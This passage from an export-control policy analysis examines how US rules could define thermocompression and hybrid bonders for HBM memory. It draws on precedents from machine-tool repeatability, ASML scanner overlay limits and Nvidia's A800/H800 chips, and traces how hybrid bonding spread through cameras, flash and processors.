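Since a definition based on accuracy alone covers too much, a drafter might add properties that distinguish an HBM bonder from an optical one. Force is a natural choice because the film method has to press thousands of bumps through a sticky film at once. Besi's thermocompression bonder can apply 250 newtons (N) and ASMPT's FIREBIRD 300 N, compared with 50 N for the standard flip-chip machine. So a second trial definition might cover bonders that have an accuracy of 2.5 µm or finer and can apply at least 100 N.

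This does exclude some machines, such as the US government laboratory bonder described in NIST's *NanoFab Tool*, which has an accuracy of 1 µm and a maximum force of 400 grams, or about 4 N. But the Leeds machine can apply 400 N, and National University of Singapore's *Die Bonder* lists another laboratory machine with ±0.5 µm accuracy and up to 500 N of force. Both would be covered, although they are built for research on many kinds of devices.

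More seriously, the force condition may leave important bonders uncontrolled. Hanmi advertises "low force bonding" as a feature of its machine for stacking chips with vias. ASMPT offers a low-pressure process on the FIREBIRD itself, though that machine's maximum force would still bring it within the definition. SK hynix's method has no film to push aside and leaves the final melting to an oven, so a bonder designed only for that method could probably work with less than 100 N. Hybrid bonders also fall outside the definition, because molecular attraction does the initial joining and their makers have no need to advertise high force. A definition based on force in effect describes the film method, so it restricts Samsung's and Micron's way of making HBM more than SK hynix's.

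Adding temperature as a parameter helps little. The two HBM bonders heat their tools to 400°C or slightly more, but so does the NIST machine. According to SEMI, the MRSI-705HF applies 500 N at up to 400°C. Its maker offers it both for thermocompression bonding and for sintering power semiconductors, the chips that switch large currents in cars and chargers. Sintering joins parts by pressing and heating a metal powder until it fuses. Many optical bonders also run hot because they use a gold-tin solder that melts at about 280°C.

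Speed separates production machines from laboratory ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that an advanced thermocompression bonder places 500 to 1,000 dies an hour and costs about $1.25 million, while a flip-chip machine places 3,000 to 10,000 an hour and costs about $450,000. Controlling only machines that place at least 500 dies an hour would exempt most research machines, which an operator loads by hand. It would also exempt AMICRA's ±1.5 µm optical bonder if that machine actually takes close to its stated limit of 15 seconds per part, or 240 parts an hour.

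However, a slower machine would not hold back a determined memory maker for long. Grunewald and Akula estimate that Chinese companies could make enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 AI chips with eight stacks each, after losing 30% of the packaged chips to faults. That means making nearly 7 million stacks, or about 55 million die placements if each stack has eight layers. A bonder that places 500 dies an hour for 8,000 hours a year makes 4 million placements a year. In theory, 14 such machines would be enough, or 28 at half the speed. Real factories fall short of the rated speed and need spare machines, but a buyer would still need few enough machines to get round a speed limit by ordering more.

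The rate of heating looks more promising than the top temperature. Besi's bonder has two heads and places up to 1,000 dies an hour, which leaves each head about 7 seconds per die. It heats at 200°C per second and cools at 100°C per second, so heating by 200°C and cooling back down takes 3 seconds. At a tenth of those rates it would take 30 seconds, and each head would place fewer than 120 dies an hour. Fast heating therefore helps make a thermocompression bonder economical, whereas a laboratory can use a slower heater. Few data sheets for other kinds of bonder give comparable rates, so it is hard to say how many optical or power-semiconductor machines a heating-rate threshold would cover. It would also not cover hybrid bonding.

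For hybrid bonders, cleanliness is probably the best parameter to combine with accuracy. Besi's machine keeps the air in its working area to ISO class 3, which allows at most 1,000 particles of 0.1 µm or larger per cubic metre. Chen and Gupta describe that class as the usual minimum for hybrid bonding. A bonder with an accuracy of 0.2 µm or finer and an ISO 3 working area would almost certainly be suited to hybrid bonding, and laser-mounting machines usually have less need for such clean air. The AMICRA NANO has filtered air and supports hybrid bonding, but it is hard to classify because its product page doesn't give an ISO class. Wafer bonders for image sensors would easily meet both conditions, so the definition would identify hybrid bonding well but would not reliably show what the tool is used to make.

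The two useful combinations describe different machines, and no single set of numbers covers both without also covering the optical bonders. A control on the whole group would therefore need one paragraph for thermocompression and another for hybrid bonding. The name of the technique would then determine much of what is controlled, and the numbers would exclude laboratory machines and slow models from each group.

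### Published proposals

Most public proposals for controlling bonders name the tool without setting technical parameters. The most specific comes from Grunewald and Akula, who suggest that the United States consider restricting hybrid bonding systems, overlay metrology and plasma dicing, but set no limits on accuracy, pitch or the number of layers. Overlay metrology tools measure how well one die layer lines up with another, and plasma dicing separates dies by etching instead of sawing.

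Their main reason is timing. They expect hybrid bonding to be critical for future HBM because it reduces stack height, improves performance and saves power, and they note that the December 2024 controls left it out. CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, has probably stockpiled enough equipment for its HBM production through 2026 or 2027, according to an analysis they cite. On that view, a control on hybrid bonding equipment would still arrive in time, while one on today's bonders might come after CXMT has already bought them.

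The choice of tools also fits the yield arithmetic, because a factory can't correct a 100 nm error that it can't measure, and sawing sheds the kind of particles that spoil hybrid bonds. Naming the measuring and cutting machines covers parts of the process that an accuracy limit on the bonder would not. As often happens with controls by name, though, the names could also cover many machines with no connection to memory. The AMICRA NANO "supports" hybrid bonding but mostly goes to makers of optical parts, and overlay metrology is standard in ordinary chip factories.

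Grunewald and Akula also want controls to follow the best tools that China can realistically make in large quantities, with regular audits to keep the controls current. A regulator could derive a numerical limit for bonders from this principle by ignoring pad sizes and pitch, finding the most accurate bonder that Chinese companies produce in volume, and setting the limit slightly tighter than that machine's accuracy. A limit of 2.5 µm would make sense for thermocompression bonders if the Chinese machine achieved ±3 µm, but if it achieved ±1.5 µm, the same limit would mostly just reduce foreign makers' sales.

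The list does not include thermocompression bonders, the machines that stack nearly all HBM today. If BIS adopted it unchanged, the bonders would remain under the existing provision in 3B991 on making several bonds at once, if any entry covers them.

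## Can a threshold be measured, and can sellers design around it?

Bonder makers measure placement accuracy in tests they design themselves, and their data sheets omit most of the test conditions. Besi rates its bonder for stacked memory at ±2 µm "@ 3 sigma" but doesn't give the test die's size or temperature, or the machine's speed. The National University of Singapore lists its laboratory bonder at ±0.5 µm with no statistical limit. A buyer can ask for a trial on its own dies, but an exporter needs the control entry to specify the test conditions, because otherwise two exporters who test differently could classify the same machine differently.

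### What a stated accuracy leaves out

A bonder's placements scatter, so any accuracy figure describes a spread of results. Suppose a machine's placements have a standard deviation of 0.8 µm in each direction, around a point 0.4 µm off target in each direction. Its maker could honestly state any of the figures below, but only some of them are under the trial limit of 2.5 µm.

| What the figure describes | Stated accuracy | Covered at 2.5 µm? |
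|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation (about 68% of placements), ignoring the constant offset | 0.8 µm | Yes |
| Two standard deviations (about 95%), ignoring the offset | 1.6 µm | Yes |
| Three standard deviations (about 99.7%), ignoring the offset | 2.4 µm | Yes |
| Three standard deviations plus the offset | 2.8 µm | No |
| Radius of a circle that holds 99.7% of placements, ignoring the offset | 2.7 µm | No |

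Die size affects measured accuracy because bonders also make small rotation errors. If a machine twists each die by 0.005°, the corner of a 2 mm die moves by about 0.1 µm and the corner of a 16 mm die by about 1 µm. Besi's machine accepts both sizes. A maker that measures at the corners will get a better accuracy figure with small dies.

Heat can matter more, because silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree Celsius. If a 10 mm die is 150°C hotter than the die below it when they touch, each edge sits about 2 µm too far out, which is as much as the machine's rated error. Chip designers can allow for predictable expansion when they position the pads, but parts of the bonder also expand as its heater cycles. A test at room temperature would miss both effects.

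Makers can also trade accuracy for speed. Chip Scale Review (2020) gives the design goals for the Katalyst flip-chip bonder as accuracy under 5 µm at 15,000 units an hour and under 3 µm at a reduced rate. If an entry controlled machines accurate to 4 µm or better, a machine that only just met those goals would be covered at the reduced rate but not at full speed.

The result also depends on when the maker measures it, because solder can move a die after the bonder has placed it. York University's *Proccess guidelines* (2019), written for users of a laboratory bonder, call gold-tin solder "slippery" and recommend holding the die with vacuum during bonding to keep it aligned. In mass reflow, surface tension can instead leave the finished joint better aligned than the initial placement. A maker learns more about the machine by measuring before bonding and more about the product by measuring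 afterward.

Even the alignment method can change the measured accuracy. Woychik and colleagues tried two methods, which they call "circle" and "cross", on a Besi hybrid bonder specified at under 200 nm. Both beat the specification, but the circle method did better, by a reported 55 nm in one direction and 76 nm in the other. If the methods use different marks on the die, as their names suggest, part of the measured accuracy depends on the customer's design.

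An entry could fix all these conditions, for example by specifying three standard deviations plus the offset, in each direction, at the corner of a 10 mm die, at full speed and before bonding. But a test simple enough to repeat anywhere, such as placing cold glass dies on a glass plate, leaves out the heat and solder that affect real memory stacks.

### How machine tools moved from accuracy to repeatability

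Regulators faced a similar problem with machine tools, the computer-controlled lathes, mills and grinders that shape precise metal parts. The control limits come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that agree on common lists of dual-use goods. For lathes, the main limit used to be on positioning accuracy. The United States tightened it from 4.5 to 3.0 µm in 2013, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2013). In December 2014, the member states replaced accuracy with "unidirectional positioning repeatability". The Bureau of Industry and Security put the change into US law through its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015).

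Accuracy describes how far a machine stops from its target. Repeatability describes how widely its stops scatter when it returns to the same position from the same direction. The difference matters because software can correct a constant error but not a random one. Take a lathe whose error grows steadily to 5 µm at the far end of an axis, while its stops at any one position scatter over a band of 1 µm:

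| | Accuracy | Covered by the old limit (3.0 µm)? | Repeatability | Covered by the new limit (1.1 µm)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a correction table in the controller | About 6 µm | No | 1 µm | Yes |
| With a correction table | About 1 µm | Yes | 1 µm | Yes |

Under the old limit, a maker could have shipped the lathe uncorrected and left the buyer to add the compensation table. The Bureau of Industry and Security called this dependence on compensation a loophole. The bureau also preferred repeatability because that measure represents the best accuracy a machine can achieve.

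The new entries tie the limit to a named test, ISO 230-2:2014. ISO's *Test code for machine tools* (2014) describes how to measure each axis directly and repeatedly at each position. Buyers can use the test when accepting a delivery, and makers can use it to rate a model. Morris's *The importance of being repeatable* examined the 1997 edition of the standard, which changed the calculation and narrowed the band that counts as repeatability. A limit that cited "ISO repeatability" without a date could therefore have changed its meaning when that edition came out.

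BIS's notes also cover variation between machines of the same model. A maker may test five machines and use the average for each axis, instead of testing every machine. If the five results are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3 µm, the average is 1.16 µm and the model falls outside the 1.1 µm limit, although two of the five machines would meet it. A model that exceeds the limit by up to 0.7 µm, which is 1.8 µm in this case, needs a fresh check every 18 months. The notes don't specify who chooses the five machines.

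Older machines are harder to classify because their makers may never have measured repeatability. The Wassenaar states noted that accuracy is generally one to three times the repeatability figure. A used lathe with an accuracy of 2.4 µm could therefore have a repeatability anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4 µm, which could be above or below a limit of 1.1 µm.

Much of this would also apply to bonders. Besi's machine calibrates itself and, as an option, lets the operator set offsets for each bonding position. A maker could ship such a bonder with a constant error of 2 µm, quote a poor accuracy and leave the customer to remove the error. A limit on scatter would prevent this. But an axis test covers less of what a bonder does. It would miss errors from the heater, the cameras and the tool that holds the die, so regulators would also need a placement test. The US entry for die bonders cites no test.

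### Overlay, and the scanner just outside the limit

A threshold can be easy enough to measure and still leave a useful machine just outside it, as happened with immersion scanners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) uses "dedicated chuck overlay", which is how accurately a scanner aligns a new pattern with one it printed earlier. Using one scanner for both patterns excludes errors caused by differences between machines. But the definition omits the statistical limit, which the same entry specifies as "mean + 3 sigma" for machines that write patterns with electron beams.

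The 2023 rule divides scanners that print features of 45 nm or less into two bands, one for overlay of 1.50 nm or less and one for overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, specifies an overlay of 1.4 nm for its NXT:2000i and 1.6 nm for its NXT:1980Di, a difference of about the width of an atom. The Netherlands had set its own limit at 1.50 nm a few weeks earlier, so it required a licence for the NXT:2000i but not for the NXT:1980Di or the older NXT:1970i.

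The United States used the second band to control those two machines. Normally, US rules cover a foreign-made machine bound for China only if controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value. For the second band, BIS cut this share to zero if the scanner was for making advanced chips. A Dutch-made NXT:1980Di for such a factory needed a US licence if it contained any controlled US part, while one for a factory making older chips could still fall under the ordinary 25% rule. BIS also exempted shipments from any country that put the same machines on its own control list. The Netherlands did so in September 2024 and took over the licensing of both models.

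BIS dealt with the near miss by adding a wider band and a condition on the buyer's use. The condition exempted sales to factories making mature chips, but it required officials to find out what each factory made, which the overlay figure alone had not. The original House version of the MATCH Act would not have used overlay at all. A similar rule for bonders might restrict machines accurate to 2.5 µm or better for every Chinese buyer, and machines accurate to between 2.5 and 4 µm only when the buyer is a memory factory. Besi's ordinary flip-chip machines would fall into the second band.

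### The A800 and H800

Nvidia showed how quickly a company can design a product around a threshold. In October 2022, BIS created entry 3A090, which covered AI chips only if they met both of its main conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was an interconnect speed of at least 600 GB/s, which is the total rate at which the chip exchanges data with chips other than memory. AI developers spread large models over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so interconnect speed affects how well the chips work as a group.

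Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a processing score of 4,992, and its interconnect runs at exactly 600 GB/s. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but a 400 GB/s interconnect. The company said customers could not program the chip to exceed the limit. In 2023, it adapted its next chip, the H100, in the same way and sold it as the H800.

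| Chip | Processing score | Interconnect (GB/s) | Covered by the 2022 limits? | Covered by the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H800 had less than half the interconnect speed of the H100 but remained very useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. Engineers can partly make up for a slow interconnect by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data. They have no comparable way to recover missing processing power, which is why Nvidia reduced interconnect speed instead.

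In October 2023, after consulting its technical advisory committees, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the old paragraph with simpler ones. A score of 4,800 was now enough for a chip to be controlled, regardless of its interconnect speed. The new text also covered weaker chips if they had enough processing power for their area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small ones. The A800 and H800 now needed a licence, but the redefinition took effect 13 months after the original rule.

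The simpler entry also covered the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, because its score exceeded 4,800. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, which scored 2,368, just below a lower limit of 2,400, and had enough silicon area to stay below the density limits too. Nvidia kept the interconnect at 900 GB/s and gave the chip faster memory than the H100. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well, citing memory bandwidth and interconnect speed.

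When an entry covers only products that meet several conditions, a seller can avoid it by missing one, and will sacrifice the property its customers value least. The trial definition of a thermocompression bonder, which requires an accuracy of 2.5 µm and a force of at least 100 N, would have this weakness. A maker could cap the force at 95 N without changing the accuracy, and the cap would matter little to a customer with a low-force process. If BIS then removed the force condition, as it removed the interconnect condition, the entry would also cover the optical bonders that the force condition was partly meant to exclude.

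### How a bonder maker could do the same

A maker's easiest response to an accuracy limit would be to rate its machine as less accurate. A data sheet states what the maker guarantees, and the machine may do better, as the Besi bonder did in the tests by Woychik and colleagues. With a limit of 2.5 µm, a maker could change the guarantee from ±2 to ±2.6 µm without changing the machine. Nvidia could not do this with the A800, because anyone who has one can measure its interconnect speed in minutes. BIS could reduce the problem by requiring a test of several machines, as it does for machine tools, or by applying the limit to the rated or the measured accuracy, whichever is finer.

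A maker could also limit the machine in software, for example by making the controller take fewer camera images before each placement or by preventing the operator from entering fine offsets. The bonder would then actually place dies less accurately and would pass a properly run test. But the motors, cameras and frame would still be capable of the finer work, so the customer could restore it just by changing the software. A reduced interconnect that customers can't reprogram is a more lasting restriction.

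A third way to design around a threshold is to upgrade the machine after delivery. Finetech, a German maker, advertises a modular design that customers can retrofit in the field throughout the machine's service life. Its brochure *Advanced Sub-Micron Bonder* (2022) makes this offer for a 0.3 µm machine, and *FINEPLACER femto pro* (2025) makes it for a 2 µm machine. Neither brochure says that a retrofit will improve accuracy. They show that bonders can be altered after delivery, but not that a customer can turn the 2 µm machine into the 0.3 µm one.

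No bonder maker is publicly known to have used any of these routes to avoid a control, and the existing US limit of ±10 µm gives them little reason to try. The via-etcher entry gives makers more reason. A maker could ship an etcher with software that holds it at 7 µm per minute, just outside the limit, and raise the speed later. The evidence for expecting such behaviour comes from Nvidia's chips and from what Chinese factories have done with scanners.

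Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes Chinese factories using reverse engineering and grey-market parts to improve the overlay, stability and output of installed immersion scanners. Fudzilla (2025) names the NXT:1980i, the machine just outside the 1.50 nm limit, as one of the older models they rely on. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* adds that factories have turned to third-party engineers as they prepare for a possible ban on servicing. These reports show that a buyer with enough money and engineers can keep improving a machine without the maker's help, but none gives the overlay after an upgrade, so they don't show that a modified scanner has crossed the 1.50 nm limit.

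A bonder may be easier to upgrade than a scanner, since it has fewer exotic parts and its cameras and motion stages are available from more suppliers. This is only an inference from how the machines work. However, a customer might struggle to get the control software to accept new hardware.

### What the 2024 rule on software keys covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed one kind of upgrade in its December 2024 rule, which puts the licence key for a controlled machine under the matching software entry. In the agency's example, a key for hardware in entry 5A992 falls under 5D992. The same paragraph covers keys that renew an existing licence, and it gives keys for software the same classification as the software. BIS called the paragraph a clarification and singled out keys for chip-design software as important, but the wording applies to other products too.

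If BIS adopted a 2.5 µm limit for bonders in 3B001, a US maker could ship a machine that software restricts to 3 µm and later email a key that improves it to 2 µm. The key would unlock performance that the entry controls, so the natural reading is that it would need a licence even if the bonder had shipped without one. Encryption rules use a similar idea. A 2015 definition of "cryptographic activation" covers secure mechanisms by which a maker switches on encryption in a particular item or for a particular customer, and gives licence keys based on serial numbers as an example.

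The rule on keys leaves several gaps for bonders:

- A key is subject only to the restrictions of the entry it falls under. The software entry that matches 3B991 is no stricter than 3B991 itself, so an ordinary Chinese buyer would generally need no licence for a key to a 3B991 bonder.
- The rule applies to keys under US jurisdiction. Besi and Hanmi could issue keys from the Netherlands and South Korea, and those countries would usually need their own rules to stop them.
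- A customer who recalibrates a bonder, writes new alignment software or fits a camera from another supplier doesn't need a key. The camera might require a licence as a "specially designed" component, but the customer's own work inside China involves no export.
- Customs officers can't inspect a code in an email. BIS would depend on the maker's records and on its willingness to refuse the sale.

Requiring a new key for a bonder every year may be more useful than it looks, because each renewal gives the maker and BIS another chance to check the customer, while a permanent key gives them only one chance.

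BIS could also define the controlled equipment to include machines that can be upgraded to meet the threshold. The machine-tool entry covers machines that, according to the maker's specifications, "can be equipped with" electronic numerical control, so a seller can't avoid the control by leaving out the controller. A bonder entry could similarly cover any machine that reaches 2.5 µm with hardware, software or calibration that its maker offers. This would address software limits and official retrofits, but not a customer's own modifications.

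Such wording would cover more machines, including some that regulators may not mean to control. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced "capable of" with "designed" or "by performing" in several entries for machines that deposit metal. It explained that the old phrase in one entry could unintentionally cover equipment for older logic chips. The same problem would arise with an electronics factory's 4 µm bonder if the maker also sold a 2 µm upgrade, even if the factory never intended to buy it.

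## How do the definitions age when mainstream products use the same tools?

A definition can stop matching its target even if sellers don't redesign their machines and buyers don't upgrade them. Ordinary products may come to need machines above the threshold, so that a control meant for AI memory also restricts camera factories. Memory makers may find that they can build the next generation without the controlled machine. Or China may learn to build the machine itself, after which the control mainly reduces foreign toolmakers' sales. All three are happening to packaging tools, as they did earlier to US limits on computers.

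### Ordinary products that use hybrid bonding

Phone cameras began using hybrid bonding ten years ago, but HBM still doesn't use it in volume. A stacked image sensor has a light-sensitive chip on top of a processing chip, and Sony used to connect the two with through-silicon vias. Its IMX260, which went into Samsung's Galaxy S7 edge in 2016, was Sony's first stacked sensor to use hybrid bonding instead, according to TechInsights' *Sony IMX260 12 MP, 1.4 µm Pixel Pitch Stacked BI CIS*. Image Sensors World's *Hybrid Bonding Review* (2020) reports that almost all makers of stacked sensors were using the technique by then. Phone makers sell more than a billion phones a year, so if even a modest share have hybrid-bonded cameras, that means hundreds of millions of sensors.

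Flash memory, which stores files in phones and computers, came next. YMTC, a Chinese company, makes the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonds the two wafers face to face. It has sold this kind of flash since 2019 and was ahead of Samsung, the world's largest memory company, in this branch of hybrid bonding. TrendForce's *Samsung Expedites Adoption of Hybrid Bonding through YMTC’s Patent Authorization* (2025) reports that Samsung planned to use the method in its 286-layer flash under a licence to YMTC's patents, but put off mass production to 2026.

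Image sensors and flash use wafer-to-wafer bonding. The first mass-market product to use die-to-wafer bonding was AMD's Ryzen 7 5800X3D, a 2022 gaming processor with an extra memory die bonded on top. AMD uses the same technique in its EPYC server processors, as I-Connect007's *IDTechEx Explores the Role of 3D Cu-Cu Hybrid Bonding* describes. In February 2024, hybrid bonding was still limited to a few AMD chips, image sensors and some makers' flash, according to Patel, Xie and Koch (2024). Intel began shipping a hybrid-bonded server processor, Clearwater Forest, in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026).

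| Year | Product | Bond pitch |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Sony phone camera sensor | 6 µm |
| 2019 | Sony phone camera sensor | 3.1 µm |
| 2022 | AMD gaming processor | About 9 µm |
| 2023 | AMD MI300 AI processor | About 9 µm |
| 2026 | Intel server processor | 9 µm |

The camera figures come from TechInsights' *The State-of-the-Art of Smartphone Imagers*. A pitch of 2.2 µm has since become common in sensors, and TechInsights expects 1.4 µm. A control on bonders for pitches of 8 µm or less would therefore cover the machine used to make a 2016 phone camera but miss the one used to make a 2023 AI processor, even though the processor is the more sensitive product.

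The number of machines is still small. Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware expected Besi's hybrid-bonding revenue to reach about €476 million in 2026, up from €36 million in 2023. One of its hybrid bonders costs about 6 billion won, or $4.3 million, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Builds Hybrid Bonding Mass Production Line* (2026). If nearly all of that revenue came from machines at that price, Besi would sell a little over 100 in 2026. Licensing officers could examine that many sales one by one. But the market is growing quickly, and most of the growth so far has come from processors. *The Quest for 3D Hybrid Bonding* (Vardaman, 2025) lists image sensors, flash, and desktop, gaming and server processors among the products in production, and HBM only as a future use.

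An accuracy limit usually covers only special products at first, and ordinary products catch up later. But ordinary products were the first to reach 0.5 µm, the trial threshold that separates hybrid bonding from solder bonding, so a limit set there would have been out of date on the day it took effect.

Controlling only die-to-wafer machines would reduce the overlap, since wafer-to-wafer machines mostly make sensors and flash. But it would still cover the bonders used to make AMD's gaming processors. This approach may also work less well each year, because Sony is developing chip-on-wafer bonding for image sensors. Vardaman explains that chip-on-wafer bonding lets Sony leave out faulty chips, which is also why memory makers prefer it. Sony has already shown chips of more than 400 mm² bonded this way at a 6 µm pitch.

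### Wide mobile memory and the HBM threshold

The HBM entry could age similarly, because its threshold of 2 GB/s per mm² also applies to mobile memory. Phone and headset makers want to run AI models on the device, and the obvious way to give those models enough memory bandwidth is to add data lines.

Apple's Vision Pro headset, on sale since February 2024, already has a chip with 256 GB/s of memory bandwidth for processing its camera images. Memory with that bandwidth exceeds the threshold if its footprint is smaller than 128 mm². The finished part is probably outside the entry because the memory shares a package with a processor, and the entry excludes packages whose dominant function is processing. That exclusion does not cover the memory dies while they are being shipped to the packaging plant.

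Samsung has described a wide mobile memory for about 2028 with more than 200 GB/s, compared with about 80 GB/s for the LPDDR5X chip in the earlier comparison. Whether the entry would cover it depends on the package:

| Footprint | Density at 200 GB/s | Covered above 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 14 mm | 1.2 | No |
| 10 × 10 mm | 2.0 | No, but only just |
| 8 × 10 mm | 2.5 | Yes |

Another approach removes the separate memory package. PieceMakers, a Taiwanese memory designer, plans to ship DRAM stacks in 2027 that are hybrid-bonded directly to the processor in edge devices, which run AI locally instead of in a data centre. *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026) describes the plan as a bet that these devices won't use HBM.

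The threshold of 2 could therefore start to catch consumer memory within a few years, but BIS could easily fix this by raising it, because HBM is moving away from the threshold faster than mobile memory is approaching it. Semiconductor Engineering projects that HBM5 will deliver 4 terabytes per second, which would be a density of 40 on the assumed footprint of 100 mm². Raising the limit to 5 would release HBM2 (2.6) and HBM2E (4.6) but still cover HBM3E (11.8) and everything after it. BIS can't do the same for bonders, because the machines used for cameras and gaming processors are as accurate as the ones that future HBM will need.

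### A taller stack kept the older bonder in use

Memory makers once expected to need hybrid bonding to fit HBM4 within the height limit for memory stacks, and Samsung publicly committed to the technique in May 2025. Through HBM3E, the industry standard allowed stacks 720 µm tall, which was enough for 12 layers joined by microbumps, but 16 would have been very hard to fit. TrendForce reported that JEDEC then allowed 775 µm for both 12-layer and 16-layer HBM4 stacks. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* dates the HBM4 standard to April 2025.

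Vardaman estimates that hybrid bonding can reduce thickness by 10–15%, which would be 72 to 108 µm in a 720 µm stack. The extra 55 µm allowed by the new limit therefore gave memory makers at least half of the height that hybrid bonding would have saved them, without requiring them to buy new machines.

JEDEC may do this again. The table shows each height limit divided by the number of memory layers, which is the average height available for one die and its joint, including a share of the base die.

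| Stack | Height limit | Room per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer HBM3E | 720 µm | 60 µm |
| 16 layers under the old limit | 720 µm | 45 µm |
| 16-layer HBM4 | 775 µm | 48 µm |
| 20 layers, lowest figure under discussion | 825 µm | 41 µm |
| 20 layers, middle figure | 900 µm | 45 µm |
| 20 layers, highest figure | 1,000 µm | 50 µm |

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, gives the range under discussion as 825 to more than 900 µm, while TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026) mentions up to 1,000 µm for a 20-layer HBM5. At 900 µm, each layer in a 20-layer stack would have only as much room as in a 16-layer stack under the old limit, which was tight enough for the industry to plan on hybrid bonding. At about 970 µm, a 20-layer stack would be no more cramped than today's 16-layer HBM4 stack. Before the limit could be raised, package designers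 would have to solve the cooling-plate problem behind it.

The delay has other causes besides height. Hybrid bonding also removes heat better, and SK hynix measured 22.8% lower thermal resistance in an 8-layer stack, according to Vardaman. But Samsung and SK hynix are now testing separate heat-removing structures for HBM5, which would reduce that advantage. Customers also need tall stacks less urgently than memory makers had expected. A memory executive cited by TrendForce thinks 12 layers will remain the main version even for HBM4E, the generation after HBM4.

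The forecasts have moved back within a single summer:

- In July 2026, industry forecasts still gave a 16-layer HBM4E as the earliest product likely to use hybrid bonding.
- On 23 August, an SK hynix vice president told the Hot Chips conference that the technique would not be ready for HBM4E. That leaves HBM5 at the earliest, as Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026) reports.
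- Four days later, Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, warned that cost and process control threatened the HBM5 date too.
- Samsung's line of about 50 hybrid bonders is due to receive its first machines around the end of 2026, but TrendForce cites reports that put large-scale production in 2029 or 2030.

SK hynix's statement deserves the most weight because the company makes HBM and has already ordered a hybrid bonding line. Samsung could still adopt hybrid bonding first. In either case, if a government had controlled only hybrid bonders in early 2025 because it expected HBM4 to need them, the machines used to make almost all HBM would have stayed uncontrolled until about the end of the decade.

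The delay also weakens the argument for controlling hybrid bonders early. Grunewald and Akula favour an early control because it would take effect before China needs the machines. If HBM production doesn't need them until 2029 or 2030, the control would still take effect in time, but Chinese toolmakers would have three or four more years to develop their own.

### What Chinese toolmakers sold and tested in 2026

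In *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding*, Hsiao (2026) reports that China's largest toolmakers are buying their way into the technology. Export controls are part of the reason. They restrict the machines for making smaller transistors, so stacking chips more densely is one of the few ways left for Chinese companies to narrow the gap. Controlling bonders would add to that incentive.

Trade-show announcements make Chinese tools look more mature than they are. A new machine normally goes to a customer for trials and earns repeat orders only after passing them. Piotech, a toolmaker in Shenyang, separates these stages in its annual report, *拓荆科技股份有限公司2025年年度报告* (2026). It reports revenue of 136 million yuan (about $19 million) from hybrid bonding equipment in 2025, up 42% on the year before. That was 2% of its total revenue, nearly all of which came from machines that deposit thin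 films.

| Company and tool | Use | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Piotech Dione 300 | Wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding | In volume production at customers, with repeat orders |
| Piotech Dione 300F eX | Bonding wafers without electrical connections | First machine of this kind passed a customer's trials |
| Piotech Dione 300 eX | Faster, more accurate wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding | New-generation machine at a customer for trials |
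| Piotech Pleione 300 | Die-to-wafer hybrid bonding, including HBM | On the product list |
| Naura Qomola HPD30 | Die-to-wafer hybrid bonding | Reported to have passed a customer's process trials |
| Hwatsing polishers and grinders | Flattening and thinning wafers | Sold for production |

Naura, one of China's biggest makers of chip equipment, showed its die-to-wafer bonder in Shanghai in March 2026. TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's report that Naura was among the first companies in China to complete process verification at a customer. Passing verification shows that the machine can do the job, but not how many dies it places per hour in daily use or how often it breaks down. Hwatsing, which exhibited at the same show, is best known for polishing machines, which are relevant here because hybrid bonding depends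 on very flat surfaces.

A control on "hybrid bonders" is awkward to draft because it would restrict both a kind of machine that China already makes and one that it is still testing. China's wafer-to-wafer bonders are in production and serve the ordinary markets for flash and image sensors. Its die-to-wafer bonders, which are closer to what Samsung plans for HBM, are at least one stage behind. None of the tools in the table is a thermocompression bonder, the kind that stacks today's HBM.

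Piotech is also developing much of the equipment used alongside the bonder. Its product list includes a machine that cleans and activates dies before bonding, one that measures alignment afterwards, and one that tests bond strength. The measuring machine is a Chinese version of the overlay metrology that Grunewald and Akula suggest controlling.

Still, production by one Chinese company doesn't make a foreign machine easy to replace. Piotech itself writes that EV Group of Austria, Tokyo Electron of Japan and a few others hold the great majority of the world market for wafer-level bonding. According to Tom's Hardware, no Chinese foundry has demonstrated mass production of logic chips with hybrid-bonded memory. A control can therefore keep some effect for years after the first Chinese machine enters service, as long as buyers would still choose the foreign one for most of their production.

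### Computer limits from 1991 to the present

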